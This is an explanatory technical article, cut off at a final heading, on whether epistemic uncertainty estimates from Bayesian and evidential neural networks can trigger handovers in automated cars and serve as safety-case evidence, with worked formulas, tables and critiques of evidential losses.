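# Epistemic uncertainty as a handover trigger and as safety-case evidence in automated driving

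## What is a handover, and why would a car's uncertainty trigger one?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while monitoring the road. No system can handle every road and situation, so its designers must also plan for when it should stop driving. A handover is any transfer of the driving task away from the normal automated function, whether to a person in the car, a person elsewhere, or a fallback function that brings the car to a stop. Usually a handover begins because something has broken or because the car is leaving the conditions its engineers designed it for. Researchers have proposed another trigger, called epistemic uncertainty, which is an estimate of how little the car's neural networks have learned about the kind of scene ahead.

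### From sensors to steering

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues describe the usual software as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) supply raw measurements. Perception uses these to identify and locate the things around the car, and to locate the car itself. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning picks a route and a path through the traffic, and control converts the path into steering and braking. Neural networks do much of this work, especially in perception. A network's behaviour comes from fitting its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to example data, rather than from written rules for what a lorry looks like.

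Perception errors carry through to the later stages of the driving software. In May 2016, the perception software of a car on driver assistance mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The error passed into motion planning, and the resulting crash was the first fatal one involving an assisted driving system. McAllister and colleagues also describe a milder, hypothetical case, in which an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path and perception misses its flashing indicator. If perception passes on only its single best answer, the later stages get no warning of the turn, but if it passes on a probability that the indicator is flashing, the planner can slow the car down. The car has little time to respond, because with a lidar range of about 100 metres and a speed of about 30 metres per second, it can generally predict no more than 3.3 seconds ahead.

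### Levels of automation and the design domain

The common vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The document is voluntary and sets no requirements. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and handovers mostly concern three of them.

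- At Level 2 the system controls steering and speed, but the human is still the driver and has to supervise it throughout.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within set limits. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but has to be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system can also bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger.

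A level describes the roles that the design assigns to the driver and the system, so a system that performs badly keeps its level. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder unaided, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot guarantee such a stop whenever one is needed.

Levels 3 and 4 apply only inside an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. An ODD might cover motorways with clear lane markings in moderate rain. Its boundary is not always sharp. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 car whose ODD requires visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where the lines are worn and keeps driving, using its map and the vehicle in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the car prompts its user to take over.

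SAE International defines two occasions for a fallback, a system failure and an exit from the ODD. A network's lack of knowledge fits neither category well. A network that misidentifies a strange object has not malfunctioned, since it computes exactly what its weights determine, and the car may be on a permitted road in permitted weather. Another of the document's examples comes close to covering this case: a Level 3 traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle and asks the user to take over. The document leaves open how the software would establish that it cannot handle the scene, and an uncertainty estimate could fill that gap.

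### Who or what takes over

The most familiar handover is to the person in the driver's seat. The car issues a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in SAE's terms and a "transition demand" in UN rules) and, at Level 3, keeps driving for at least several seconds. There is a separate experimental literature on whether people can take over well in that time.

Remote staff can receive a handover in two ways. In remote assistance, the car keeps the driving task and a person elsewhere gives it information or advice. SAE's example is a Level 4 car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the remote person steers and brakes.

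The remaining option is a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM), in which the vehicle brings itself to a stable stopped state, the minimal risk condition, without human help. It may stop in its lane or leave the traffic altogether, depending on what the fault, the road and the situation at the time allow. The terminology is still unsettled. A drafting proposal of May 2026, listed on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the new UN rules.

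### A trailer in the rain

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving on a motorway in heavy rain while its user reads in the driver's seat. Some distance ahead, a trailer lies on its side across the lane, with its underside facing the traffic. The training data for the car's perception network included no trailers of this kind, upright or overturned.

Some handovers on this trip don't need a neural network. If the manufacturer has set a maximum rain intensity, a rain sensor can trigger a takeover request when the rain exceeds it. If the system works only on mapped motorway, the car can use its map position to trigger one before the last exit. Someone defined both limits in advance and specified how to measure each. But if the rain stays just below the limit and the mapped motorway continues for another forty kilometres, neither check triggers a request, even though the trailer is still there.

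The car's response depends on perception. If radar or lidar detects something solid, the car can brake without identifying it. If the network labels the trailer as an ordinary lorry, the mistake probably does little harm as long as the position is right. The dangerous case is the one from 2016, in which the network classifies the trailer as road surface or sky with high confidence and the planner drives on. No ODD limit covers this case, and unless another sensor detects the trailer, the only warning might be an estimate that the network's output is based on very little learning about scenes like this.

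The uncertainty estimate might not reveal the error, because it usually comes from the same network that misread the trailer. Many perception networks also attach uncertainty only to the objects they detect. If such a network detects nothing where the trailer is, it produces no uncertainty estimate for it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene, and more training data would not remove it. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gives raindrops and sun glare as examples. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Corbière's examples are a snow-covered road and a rickshaw, for a network trained on neither.

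On the wet motorway, spray that hides the edge of a lorry produces aleatoric uncertainty, and the unfamiliar trailer produces epistemic uncertainty. A trigger that responded to total uncertainty could fire for kilometres of ordinary spray, which is one reason to estimate the epistemic part separately. Heavy rain can also produce epistemic uncertainty if the training images contain hardly any of it.

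The trailer is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A car developed with data from California has the same problem on a larger scale when it drives on snowy Russian roads. Networks often remain confident under such a shift. Corbière shows a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle that labelled a photograph of a house number as a bird, with high confidence.

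A network is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match observed frequencies. For example, of all the objects to which it gave a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian, about 90% should be pedestrians. Engineers check this by sorting a test set's predictions into bins by probability and plotting the share of correct ones in each bin. The result is an average over that test set, so good calibration on a set with no overturned trailers is not evidence that the network's probabilities are reliable for overturned trailers.

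The proposal to use epistemic uncertainty for vehicle safety took shape around 2017, largely in Cambridge, out of Bayesian deep learning. This approach replaces the single fitted set of weights with a probability distribution over all the sets that the training data leave plausible. Exact calculation is out of reach for large networks, so Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, approximated it by running each image through the network many times, with a different random part of the network switched off on each run. For a quantity such as the distance to an object, run *t* yields an estimate ŷ_t and a predicted noise variance σ̂_t². Over *T* runs the total variance is roughly

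$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{2} - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^{2}\right] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{\sigma}_t^{2}$$

The expression in square brackets is the epistemic part, which measures how much the runs disagree. If the data had completely determined the weights, all runs would agree and this expression would be zero. The last term is the aleatoric part, the average noise that the network predicts.

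Kendall and Gal then tested whether the two parts behave as their definitions imply. They trained a network to label the pixels of road scenes, then tested it on pictures of indoor rooms. Its epistemic measure rose nearly ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths). They describe aleatoric uncertainty as roughly constant across such changes, and it did stay roughly constant in a separate test on estimating depth (0.485 against 0.461). In the pixel-labelling test, though, it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. So the test separated the two kinds of uncertainty, but only partly. The change from streets to indoor rooms is also much larger than a change from upright trailers to overturned ones.

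Speed was the other obstacle. One pass took 150 milliseconds on the graphics card Kendall and Gal used, and running fifty passes often took fifty times as long, or 7.5 seconds per image. This is more than twice the 3.3-second horizon of the prediction stage. They left real-time epistemic uncertainty as an open problem. Evidential models are one later approach to it, and they output the parameters of a distribution over their own predictions in one pass.

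In 2017, McAllister and colleagues mainly wanted each stage of the pipeline to pass its uncertainty to the next, so that the planner could drive more cautiously. They mention a handover only in a list of ways to explain a car's behaviour to the people in it, which includes an alarm that sounds when the car "does not know what to do" and the passenger has to take control. By 2022, Corbière was presenting an alarm or a return of control to the user as a main reason for estimating uncertainty. Kendall and Gal, and later Corbière, suggest that a high uncertainty value could have helped to avert the 2016 crash. That is plausible, but they did not test it on the crash itself.

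### A signal in the vehicle and a number for an assessor

Papers on this topic often conflate two uses of an uncertainty estimate. The first is as a signal in a runtime monitor, a component that checks the driving function during operation and can trigger a response. In the trailer example, the monitor would compare the epistemic uncertainty of each perception output with a threshold and start a takeover request, or an MRM, when the uncertainty exceeds it.

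The other use is in an argument to an assessor, which falls under a branch of safety engineering called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still fall short of what the situation requires. A car that hits the trailer while every component is working has a SOTIF problem. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the overturned trailer is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody records it.

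A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. For the example car, it would have to include a claim about stationary obstacles on motorways in rain, and test results to support that claim. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted rules based on a safety case on 24 June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need audited safety management over the system's whole life and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road.

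In 2020, two Bosch engineers, Gansch and Adee, separated the two uses in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They put networks that output epistemic uncertainty under "uncertainty tolerance", meaning features that help a running system cope. They put estimates of how much uncertainty remains, which inform the decision to release a product, under "uncertainty forecasting". They also define a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for things missing altogether from the designers' models, and they expect that tolerance methods can hardly cope with it. The trailer arguably belongs in this category. Kendall and Gal, by contrast, recommend epistemic uncertainty for situations unlike those in a model's training data. The disagreement is over whether a network's uncertainty estimate reliably rises for something absent from its training, which only experiments can settle.

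An uncertainty estimate can be useful for triggering handovers without being adequate evidence for a safety case. To trigger handovers, a monitor only needs to score dangerous misreadings above harmless scenes. Squaring every score and the threshold would not change when the monitor fires, but the scores would lose any meaning they had as probabilities. Similarly, a monitor that catches nine of ten misread objects on a test track could be well worth having in a car, provided it does not also fire at every bridge. To base a claim about risk on that result, the manufacturer would still need to know how often misread objects occur on real motorways and whether the ten on the track resemble them.

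Conversely, a perfectly calibrated network can be useless as a handover trigger. Suppose a network gives every output a probability of 0.99 and is right 99 times in 100 on the test roads. Its manufacturer could truthfully report perfect calibration on those roads, but the trailer would get the same 0.99 as everything else. A low average epistemic uncertainty over a long test drive would not be enough for an assessor either, because the average could be low whether the network has learned its roads thoroughly or stays confident about things it has never encountered.

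## How does an evidential model compute its epistemic uncertainty?

An evidential model estimates epistemic uncertainty in a single run, instead of the repeated runs Kendall and Gal use. Its last layer outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions, and a wide distribution counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) sets out the standard version for classification, such as deciding whether an object is a car or a pedestrian. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) does the same for continuous quantities such as distance.

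### From evidence to vacuity

An ordinary classifier ends with a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Three scores of 0 give each class a probability of one third, and so do three scores of 10. The output is therefore the same whether an input shows equally strong signs of every class or no recognisable signs of any.

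Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others as they are. Each of the *K* classes then has a non-negative number $e_k$, its evidence. The rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution is a complete set of class probabilities. The sum of the $\alpha_k$ is the Dirichlet strength *S*, and the distribution gets narrower as *S* grows. The expected probability of class *k* is $\hat{p}_k$, and *u* is the vacuity, the model's epistemic uncertainty. With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ equals 1, all sets of class probabilities are equally likely under the Dirichlet distribution, and vacuity is 1. The formulas come from subjective logic,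 a theory of reasoning with incomplete evidence, in which each class has a belief of $e_k/S$ and the beliefs and vacuity add up to 1.

For a classifier with the classes car, pedestrian and background, the last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the car probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

| Evidence (car, pedestrian, background) | *S* | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Spread of car probability |
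|---|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 |

Evidence of (27, 0, 0) might come from a car in plain view, and (2, 0, 0) from an odd shape that faintly resembles one. In the (9, 9, 9) row, the class is ambiguous even though the model has plenty of evidence. A life-size picture of a pedestrian on the side of a van might produce this result, because the image contains familiar but conflicting signs of all three classes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of conflict dissonance. A softmax would give the same probabilities for (9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0), but their vacuity differs.

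A monitor with a vacuity threshold of 0.5 would trigger on (2, 0, 0) but not on (9, 9, 9), although the network's best guess has a lower probability in the ambiguous second case. So a vehicle that relies on vacuity also needs to check the class probabilities.

Vacuity is also less independent of the probabilities than it looks. Every class keeps at least $1/S$ of the probability, whatever the evidence, and this puts a ceiling on vacuity:

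$$u \le \frac{K}{K-1}\,(1-\hat{p}_{\max})$$

With three classes, an output that gives one class a probability of 0.99 can't have a vacuity above 0.015. If an evidential network labels the overturned trailer as background with that probability, its vacuity will be too low for any sensible threshold to flag the mistake. The method can help with such a trailer only if training leads the network to produce little evidence for any class when it sees one, which would also lower the probability.

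The number of classes also changes the scale of vacuity. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, evidence of 40 for one class gives a strength of 50 and a vacuity of 0.2. With three classes, the same evidence would give a vacuity of 3/43, or about 0.07. An engineer who adds classes to a network therefore has to set the vacuity threshold again.

The evidence for a class is the output of a fitted function, and what it means depends on how the loss shaped that function. It is not a count, although the word suggests one, so evidence of 27 for "car" does not mean that 27 training images resembled this one.

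### The loss and its regulariser

A loss is the quantity that training minimises. Sensoy and colleagues considered three and chose the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, because the other two gave excessively high beliefs and trained less stably. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

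The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the object really is a car, the loss is about 0.01 for (27, 0, 0), 0.33 for (2, 0, 0), 0.69 for (9, 9, 9) and 0.83 for (0, 0, 0). More evidence for the right class lowers the loss, as it should. But (9, 9, 9) also has a lower loss than (0, 0, 0), although their predictions are identical. A network trained on this loss alone could therefore reduce it by adding evidence that doesn't improve its predictions.

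Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a regulariser, an extra penalty on misleading evidence:

$$\lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\right]$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The parameters $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$ are the predicted parameters with the evidence for the correct class removed, so the penalty ignores that evidence. For evidence (27, 0, 0), the penalty is zero if the object is a car and about 4.1 if it is a pedestrian. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Without this gradual increase, the network could settle too early on zero evidence for examples it would later have learned to classify.

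The regulariser has an awkward effect on ambiguous scenes. For (9, 9, 9) the penalty is about 2.2 whichever class is correct, which brings the total loss at full weight to 2.9, against 0.83 for no evidence at all. So training pushes the network away from the output that represents ambiguity without ignorance, and towards the one that represents ignorance. A trained network may well report high vacuity for a scene that is merely ambiguous. (Formal proofs that such losses misrepresent ignorance go further than this arithmetic.)

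In the original tests, changing the output layer reduced accuracy little, if at all. The evidential network classified 99.3% of handwritten digits correctly, against 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network, and 83% against 76% on small photographs of five kinds of animal and vehicle. To compare uncertainty across methods, Sensoy and colleagues used the entropy of the expected probabilities, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Entropy is the same for evidence counts of (9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0), so these comparisons test the probabilities the method produces and leave vacuity mostly untested.

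### Distances and steering commands

For a continuous quantity, Amini and colleagues assume that the true value follows a normal distribution with unknown mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The network outputs four numbers in place of one: *γ*, *ν*, *α* and *β*. (This *α* is separate from the Dirichlet parameters.) They define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes how uncertain the mean and the variance themselves are:

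$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\gamma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The prediction is *γ*. The number *ν* acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the mean, and *α* as a similar count behind the variance. Both kinds of uncertainty then follow from short formulas:

$$\text{aleatoric: } \ \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1} \qquad\qquad \text{epistemic: } \ \mathrm{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

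Suppose the network estimates that a lorry is 40 metres ahead, with *α* = 3 throughout.

| Scene | *ν* | *β* | Aleatoric variance (standard deviation) | Epistemic variance (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lorry, dry road | 25 | 2 | 1 m² (1 m) | 0.04 m² (0.2 m) |
| Unfamiliar trailer, dry road | 0.25 | 2 | 1 m² (1 m) | 4 m² (2 m) |
| Familiar lorry, heavy spray | 25 | 18 | 9 m² (3 m) | 0.36 m² (0.6 m) |

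In the trailer row, the noise is unchanged and the epistemic term is much larger, as a designer would hope. In the spray row, the epistemic standard deviation has tripled even though the evidence *ν* is unchanged, because the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by *ν*, as *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) states. A monitor that starts a handover at an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5 metres would do so in the spray, although the network has learned plenty about lorries. Setting the threshold on *ν* would avoid this, provided that training makes *ν* reflect the amount of evidence. The same formulas apply to a steering command, with *γ* as the steering angle and both variances in squared degrees.

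Training again combines a fit to the data with a penalty on evidence. The fit is a likelihood: averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a Student-t distribution for the target, which is a bell curve with heavier tails, and training makes the observed values likely under it. The penalty for an example with true value *y* is

$$\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

If the lorry is actually 43 metres away, the error is 3 metres. The penalty is 159*λ* with *ν* = 25 and 10.5*λ* with *ν* = 0.25. The same error is therefore penalised less when the network has less evidence for its prediction. Amini and colleagues had first tried a counterpart of the Kullback-Leibler penalty used for classifiers, but the divergence is undefined when the reference distribution has zero evidence. When they used a tiny positive amount instead, the result was extremely sensitive to the amount chosen.

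The coefficient *λ* strongly affects the estimate. In a test on a cubic curve, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range disappeared as Amini and colleagues reduced *λ*, and grew too large when they raised it too far. They used 0.01 for the curve and 0.1 for estimating depth from photographs. The amount of epistemic uncertainty therefore depends partly on a person's choice. The likelihood can't determine how to divide the uncertainty between noise and ignorance, because it depends on *β* and *ν* only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites a related finding by Meinert and colleagues that the training objective has a degenerate optimum.

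Amini and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They relied on experimental evidence instead.

### Posterior networks

Posterior networks are an attempt to build that missing behaviour into the model. An encoder first compresses the image into a short list of numbers, which amounts to a point *z* in a space of a few dimensions. A density model then estimates, for each class, how densely the training examples of that class lie around the point. The evidence for class *k* is that density multiplied by the number of training examples of the class:

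$$e_k = N_k \, p(z \mid k)$$

The rest of the computation is the same as in the standard classifier, with $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and vacuity $K/S$. With 10,000 training images of cars, a density of 0.0027 gives the evidence of 27 from the first table, and a density of 0.0002 gives 2. A probability density must integrate to one over the whole space, so it can't be high everywhere. It falls towards zero far enough from all the training points, so vacuity rises towards 1 there without needing a penalty to raise it.

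However, this protection depends on where the encoder places each image. If it places the overturned trailer at the same point as ordinary lorries, the density there is high and so is the evidence. The evidence isn't a true count here either, because it depends on the scale of the space. Doubling every coordinate of a six-dimensional space leaves the same images as neighbours but divides every density, and therefore the evidence, by 64.

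For regression, the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists a version by Charpentier and colleagues that uses the same normal-inverse-gamma distribution as Amini's method. It also lists a normal-Wishart model, which extends the idea to several quantities at once, such as the two coordinates of an object on the road. Names in this literature overlap, and Gao and colleagues also count Sensoy's classifier as a posterior network because it outputs the parameters of a distribution that already takes evidence into account. Prior networks, a related design, learn high uncertainty from examples of unfamiliar data supplied during training.

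### Evidential heads in driving networks

Many driving networks combine sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the car's surroundings seen from above. Bird's-eye-view segmentation assigns each grid cell to a class, such as vehicle or not vehicle. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built evidential versions of three existing camera-based networks. One, Lift-Splat-Shoot, predicts a range of depths for the camera image and projects the features onto the grid. Another, Cross-View Transformer, uses attention, a mechanism that weights the relevant parts of each image, to learn how camera images correspond to the grid.

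Yu and colleagues changed the architecture only slightly, replacing the final softmax with a ReLU and adding one to the result. Each cell then has its own Dirichlet distribution and vacuity, even where the network detects nothing, such as in cells occupied by an unrecognised trailer.

Most of the work went into the loss function. The usual starting point for these networks is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, one of two losses that Sensoy and colleagues tried but did not adopt. For a cell whose correct class is *c*, it equals $\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_c)$, where *ψ* is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. This loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows, even for cells that the network already classifies well. The great majority of cells in a road grid are easy background, so they can dominate training and drive the evidence up.

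Yu and colleagues' replacement, Uncertainty-Focal-Cross-Entropy (UFCE), reduces the weight of easy cells:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UFCE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{p}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\left[-(1-p_c)^{\gamma}\log p_c\right]$$

The designer chooses *γ*, and setting *γ* = 0 gives the older loss. In the car examples from the first table, setting *γ* = 1 lowers the loss from 0.070 to 0.007 for (27, 0, 0) and from 0.58 to 0.31 for (2, 0, 0). The loss for the harder cell, (2, 0, 0), therefore rises from about eight times that of the easier one to about 45 times. In an example that Yu and colleagues plot, the new loss has a steeper gradient than the old one when the correct class has a probability below about 0.4, and a shallower gradient above that.

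They added two further terms. One multiplies the loss for each cell by $1+\xi u$, where *u* is the cell's vacuity at the previous training step and *ξ* is another setting, so that cells with little evidence count for more. This is meant to cut false alarms in ordinary cells next to an unfamiliar object. The other term trains the network to output zero evidence for objects that stand in for the unknown. These were bicycles in real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, and bears, horses, cows and elephants in the CARLA driving simulator. The complete system therefore loses one advantage of the original method, which needed no examples of unfamiliar objects.

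Three-dimensional object detection needs a different output, because the number of objects varies from scene to scene. The detectors that Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, adapted work from lidar, or from lidar and cameras together. They contain a heatmap head, a final layer that estimates for each grid cell and each class the probability that an object of that class has its centre there. Durasov and colleagues doubled the number of outputs of this layer. For every cell and class it now produces evidence for an object and evidence against one. Adding one to each gives the two parameters of a Beta distribution, the two-outcome form of the Dirichlet:

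$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Evidence of 27 for a car and none against gives a probability of 0.97 and an uncertainty of 0.03. With no evidence either way, both are 0.5. This *U* is half the vacuity that the standard formula would give for two outcomes, so thresholds from the segmentation networks don't apply to it. The loss again gives less weight to easy cells and also reduces the penalty for a false detection close to a real object's centre. A regulariser pulls misleading evidence towards zero, with a coefficient of only 0.0001.

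A handover decision needs fewer numbers than one per cell and class, so the uncertainty values have to be combined. For a whole scene, Durasov and colleagues average the uncertainty over all cells. On a grid of 40,000 cells, a trailer that raised fifty of them from 0.03 to 0.5 would move the average by about 0.0006. The average therefore suits a change that affects the entire scene, such as fog, but would probably miss a single strange object. For a detected box, they take the lowest uncertainty value inside it, which is a lenient choice for a safety monitor. They also trained a separate head to look for missed objects. It considers only cells where the detector's probability of an object is below 5%, and uses the detector's internal features, the probability and the uncertainty to estimate whether an object is there. This method is the most relevant of the three to the trailer on the motorway,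 because it targets objects that perception has missed.

### The cost of one pass and of many

The main alternatives to an evidential model estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same input disagree. A deep ensemble gets these predictions from several networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout, Kendall and Gal's method, gets them by running one network repeatedly with random alterations. Amini and colleagues timed all three methods on depth estimation from small images, and Yu and colleagues timed them on Lift-Splat-Shoot.

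| | Evidential | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per image | 1 | 1 per member | 1 per sample |
| Depth network: passes | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Depth network: parameters | 7.8 million | 39.2 million | 7.8 million |
| Depth network: time per image | 3 ms | 10 ms | 31 ms |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot: passes | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot: training time | 10 hours | 30 hours | 10 hours |
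| Lift-Splat-Shoot: time per image | 51 ms | 147 ms | 457 ms |

An ensemble needs extra memory and training time, while dropout adds the most delay. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 1.5 metres during the evidential network's 51 milliseconds, 4.4 metres during the ensemble's 147 and nearly 14 metres during dropout's 457. The timings come from research graphics cards, where the ensemble members in Amini's test could run in parallel. A car's computer also has to run prediction, planning and other tasks, so it may have less capacity to run ensemble members in parallel.

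Using a single pass has other advantages for a vehicle maker. An evidential network has fixed weights, so the same image always produces the same output, and an engineer who replays a recorded incident will see the uncertainty value that the car computed on the road. With dropout, the value changes from run to run unless someone fixes the random choices. The maker also has only one network to store, update and validate for each release, whereas an ensemble has three or five. The industry has shown its interest by supporting and taking part in the research. One of Sensoy's co-authors worked at Bosch, the Toyota Research Institute supported Amini's study, and most of Durasov's co-authors worked at NVIDIA, which makes computers for cars.

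The computational argument against ensembles is weaker than it was in 2017. Yu and colleagues' ensemble of three networks took 32 milliseconds on the faster Cross-View Transformer, less than the single evidential pass through Lift-Splat-Shoot. They found vehicles about equally well, with overlap scores of 0.344 and 0.343 (1 would be a perfect match with the true outlines). A manufacturer with enough memory for three networks could choose the ensemble on speed alone.

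Softmax entropy and the energy score, which is computed from an ordinary network's raw scores, also take one pass and need no change to the network. On Lift-Splat-Shoot, the energy score took 54 milliseconds, about as long as the evidential model. An evidential model therefore saves no computation over these methods, and the case for it depends on whether its epistemic uncertainty better estimates what the network has not learned.

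## Does the number measure ignorance, and can it be calibrated?

An evidential network learns its vacuity and its class probabilities in the same training run. There is good reason to trust the probabilities, because with a suitable loss, such as the squared error, a network gets the lowest average loss by outputting the true ones. Since 2022, several papers have examined whether anything similar holds for epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't for the usual evidential losses, although the proofs rest on different assumptions and some contain an error.

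### One label per image

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) starts from the fact that training labels don't show how uncertain a network should be about a probability. Suppose 70% of the objects with a certain appearance are pedestrians. In a large data set, about 70% of the labels for such objects will be "pedestrian", so the labels carry information about the probability. But an evidential network has to output a distribution over that probability. Fitting such a distribution in the ordinary way would take a sample of different values, such as 0.65, 0.7 and 0.74, and no such sample can exist because the true probability is one fixed number. The width of the distribution describes what the network has learned, so the labels can't show how wide it should be.

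Bengs and colleagues reduced the problem to a coin with an unknown chance of heads and set two minimum requirements for a loss. First, the expected uncertainty should never rise as tosses accumulate, and at some point should fall. Second, with unlimited tosses, the distribution should shrink to the true chance of heads.

A loss without a regulariser fails the first requirement. In Sensoy's squared-error loss, for example, the network can always reduce the variance term by raising the strength *S*. After seven heads in ten tosses, the loss is lowest when the network outputs a probability of 0.7 with infinite strength, and therefore zero vacuity, and the same output is best after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues proved this for every loss that is convex in the predicted probability, which includes the squared error and the cross-entropy.

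The regulariser prevents the collapse by pulling the distribution towards the uniform one, but the width then depends partly on the regulariser's weight *λ* and on the coin's bias. If the coin is fair, a wide distribution fits the data almost as well as a narrow one around 0.5, so the regularised loss may be lower for a wide distribution even after enough tosses to show that the coin is fair.

Two further theorems in the same paper were meant to show that a large *λ* violates the second requirement and a small *λ* violates the first. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to zero instead of minus infinity. The theorem about small *λ* fails once this is corrected. The conclusion about large *λ* still holds, because a later theorem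 by Shen and colleagues implies it for every positive *λ*.

Bengs and colleagues also ran a simulation. The table gives the average entropy of the loss-minimising distribution for a fair coin, on a scale from 0 (a single point) to 9.97 (the uniform distribution).

| *λ* | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
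| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

In the lower three rows, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by *λ*. For example, 1,000 tosses at 0.1 and 100,000 tosses at 10 both give 4.9. The uncertainty falls as data accumulate, which looks better for evidential learning than the paper's conclusion. However, this pattern results from adding the penalty once to the summed loss of all tosses, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. Evidential losses add the penalty for every training example, so its total weight grows with the data, and with a fixed *λ* extra tosses would not narrow the distribution at all.

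### Retraining as a yardstick

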